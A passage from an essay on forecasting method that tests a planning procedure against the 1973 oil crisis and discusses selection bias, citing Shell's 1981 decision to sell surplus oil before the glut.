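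For her dated observations, she could have asked whether another exporter would cap its production by the end of the year, and whether Saudi Arabia would commit money to the 20 million barrels a day of capacity that the forecasts required. A huge discovery in a populous country that needed the income would have been evidence for cheap oil. She could easily have checked each in the trade press.

A war belongs under the fourth step. She could not have known about Egypt's plans, but she could have prepared for a sudden loss of supply from any cause. The procedure might have improved most on what governments did at this step, because a plan based on the number of barrels lost would have covered a general cut in production as well as another selective embargo.

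The procedure still would not have led her to anticipate a fourfold price rise. It would have led her to anticipate stagflation only if she had listed as a condition that governments could cure unemployment without fuelling inflation, and few people in early 1973 thought of that as an assumption.

People use 1973 as a test because the trend broke, so it also has the selection problem that limits AI Impacts' figures. A fair test needs cases in which everyone expected a break that never came. The oil industry had one after war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, when companies other than Shell stockpiled oil against a new shortage. The *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article credits Shell with selling its surplus in 1981, before a glut became apparent and prices collapsed. A planner whose only lesson from 1973 was to assume a crisis instead of the trend would have stockpiled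 too.
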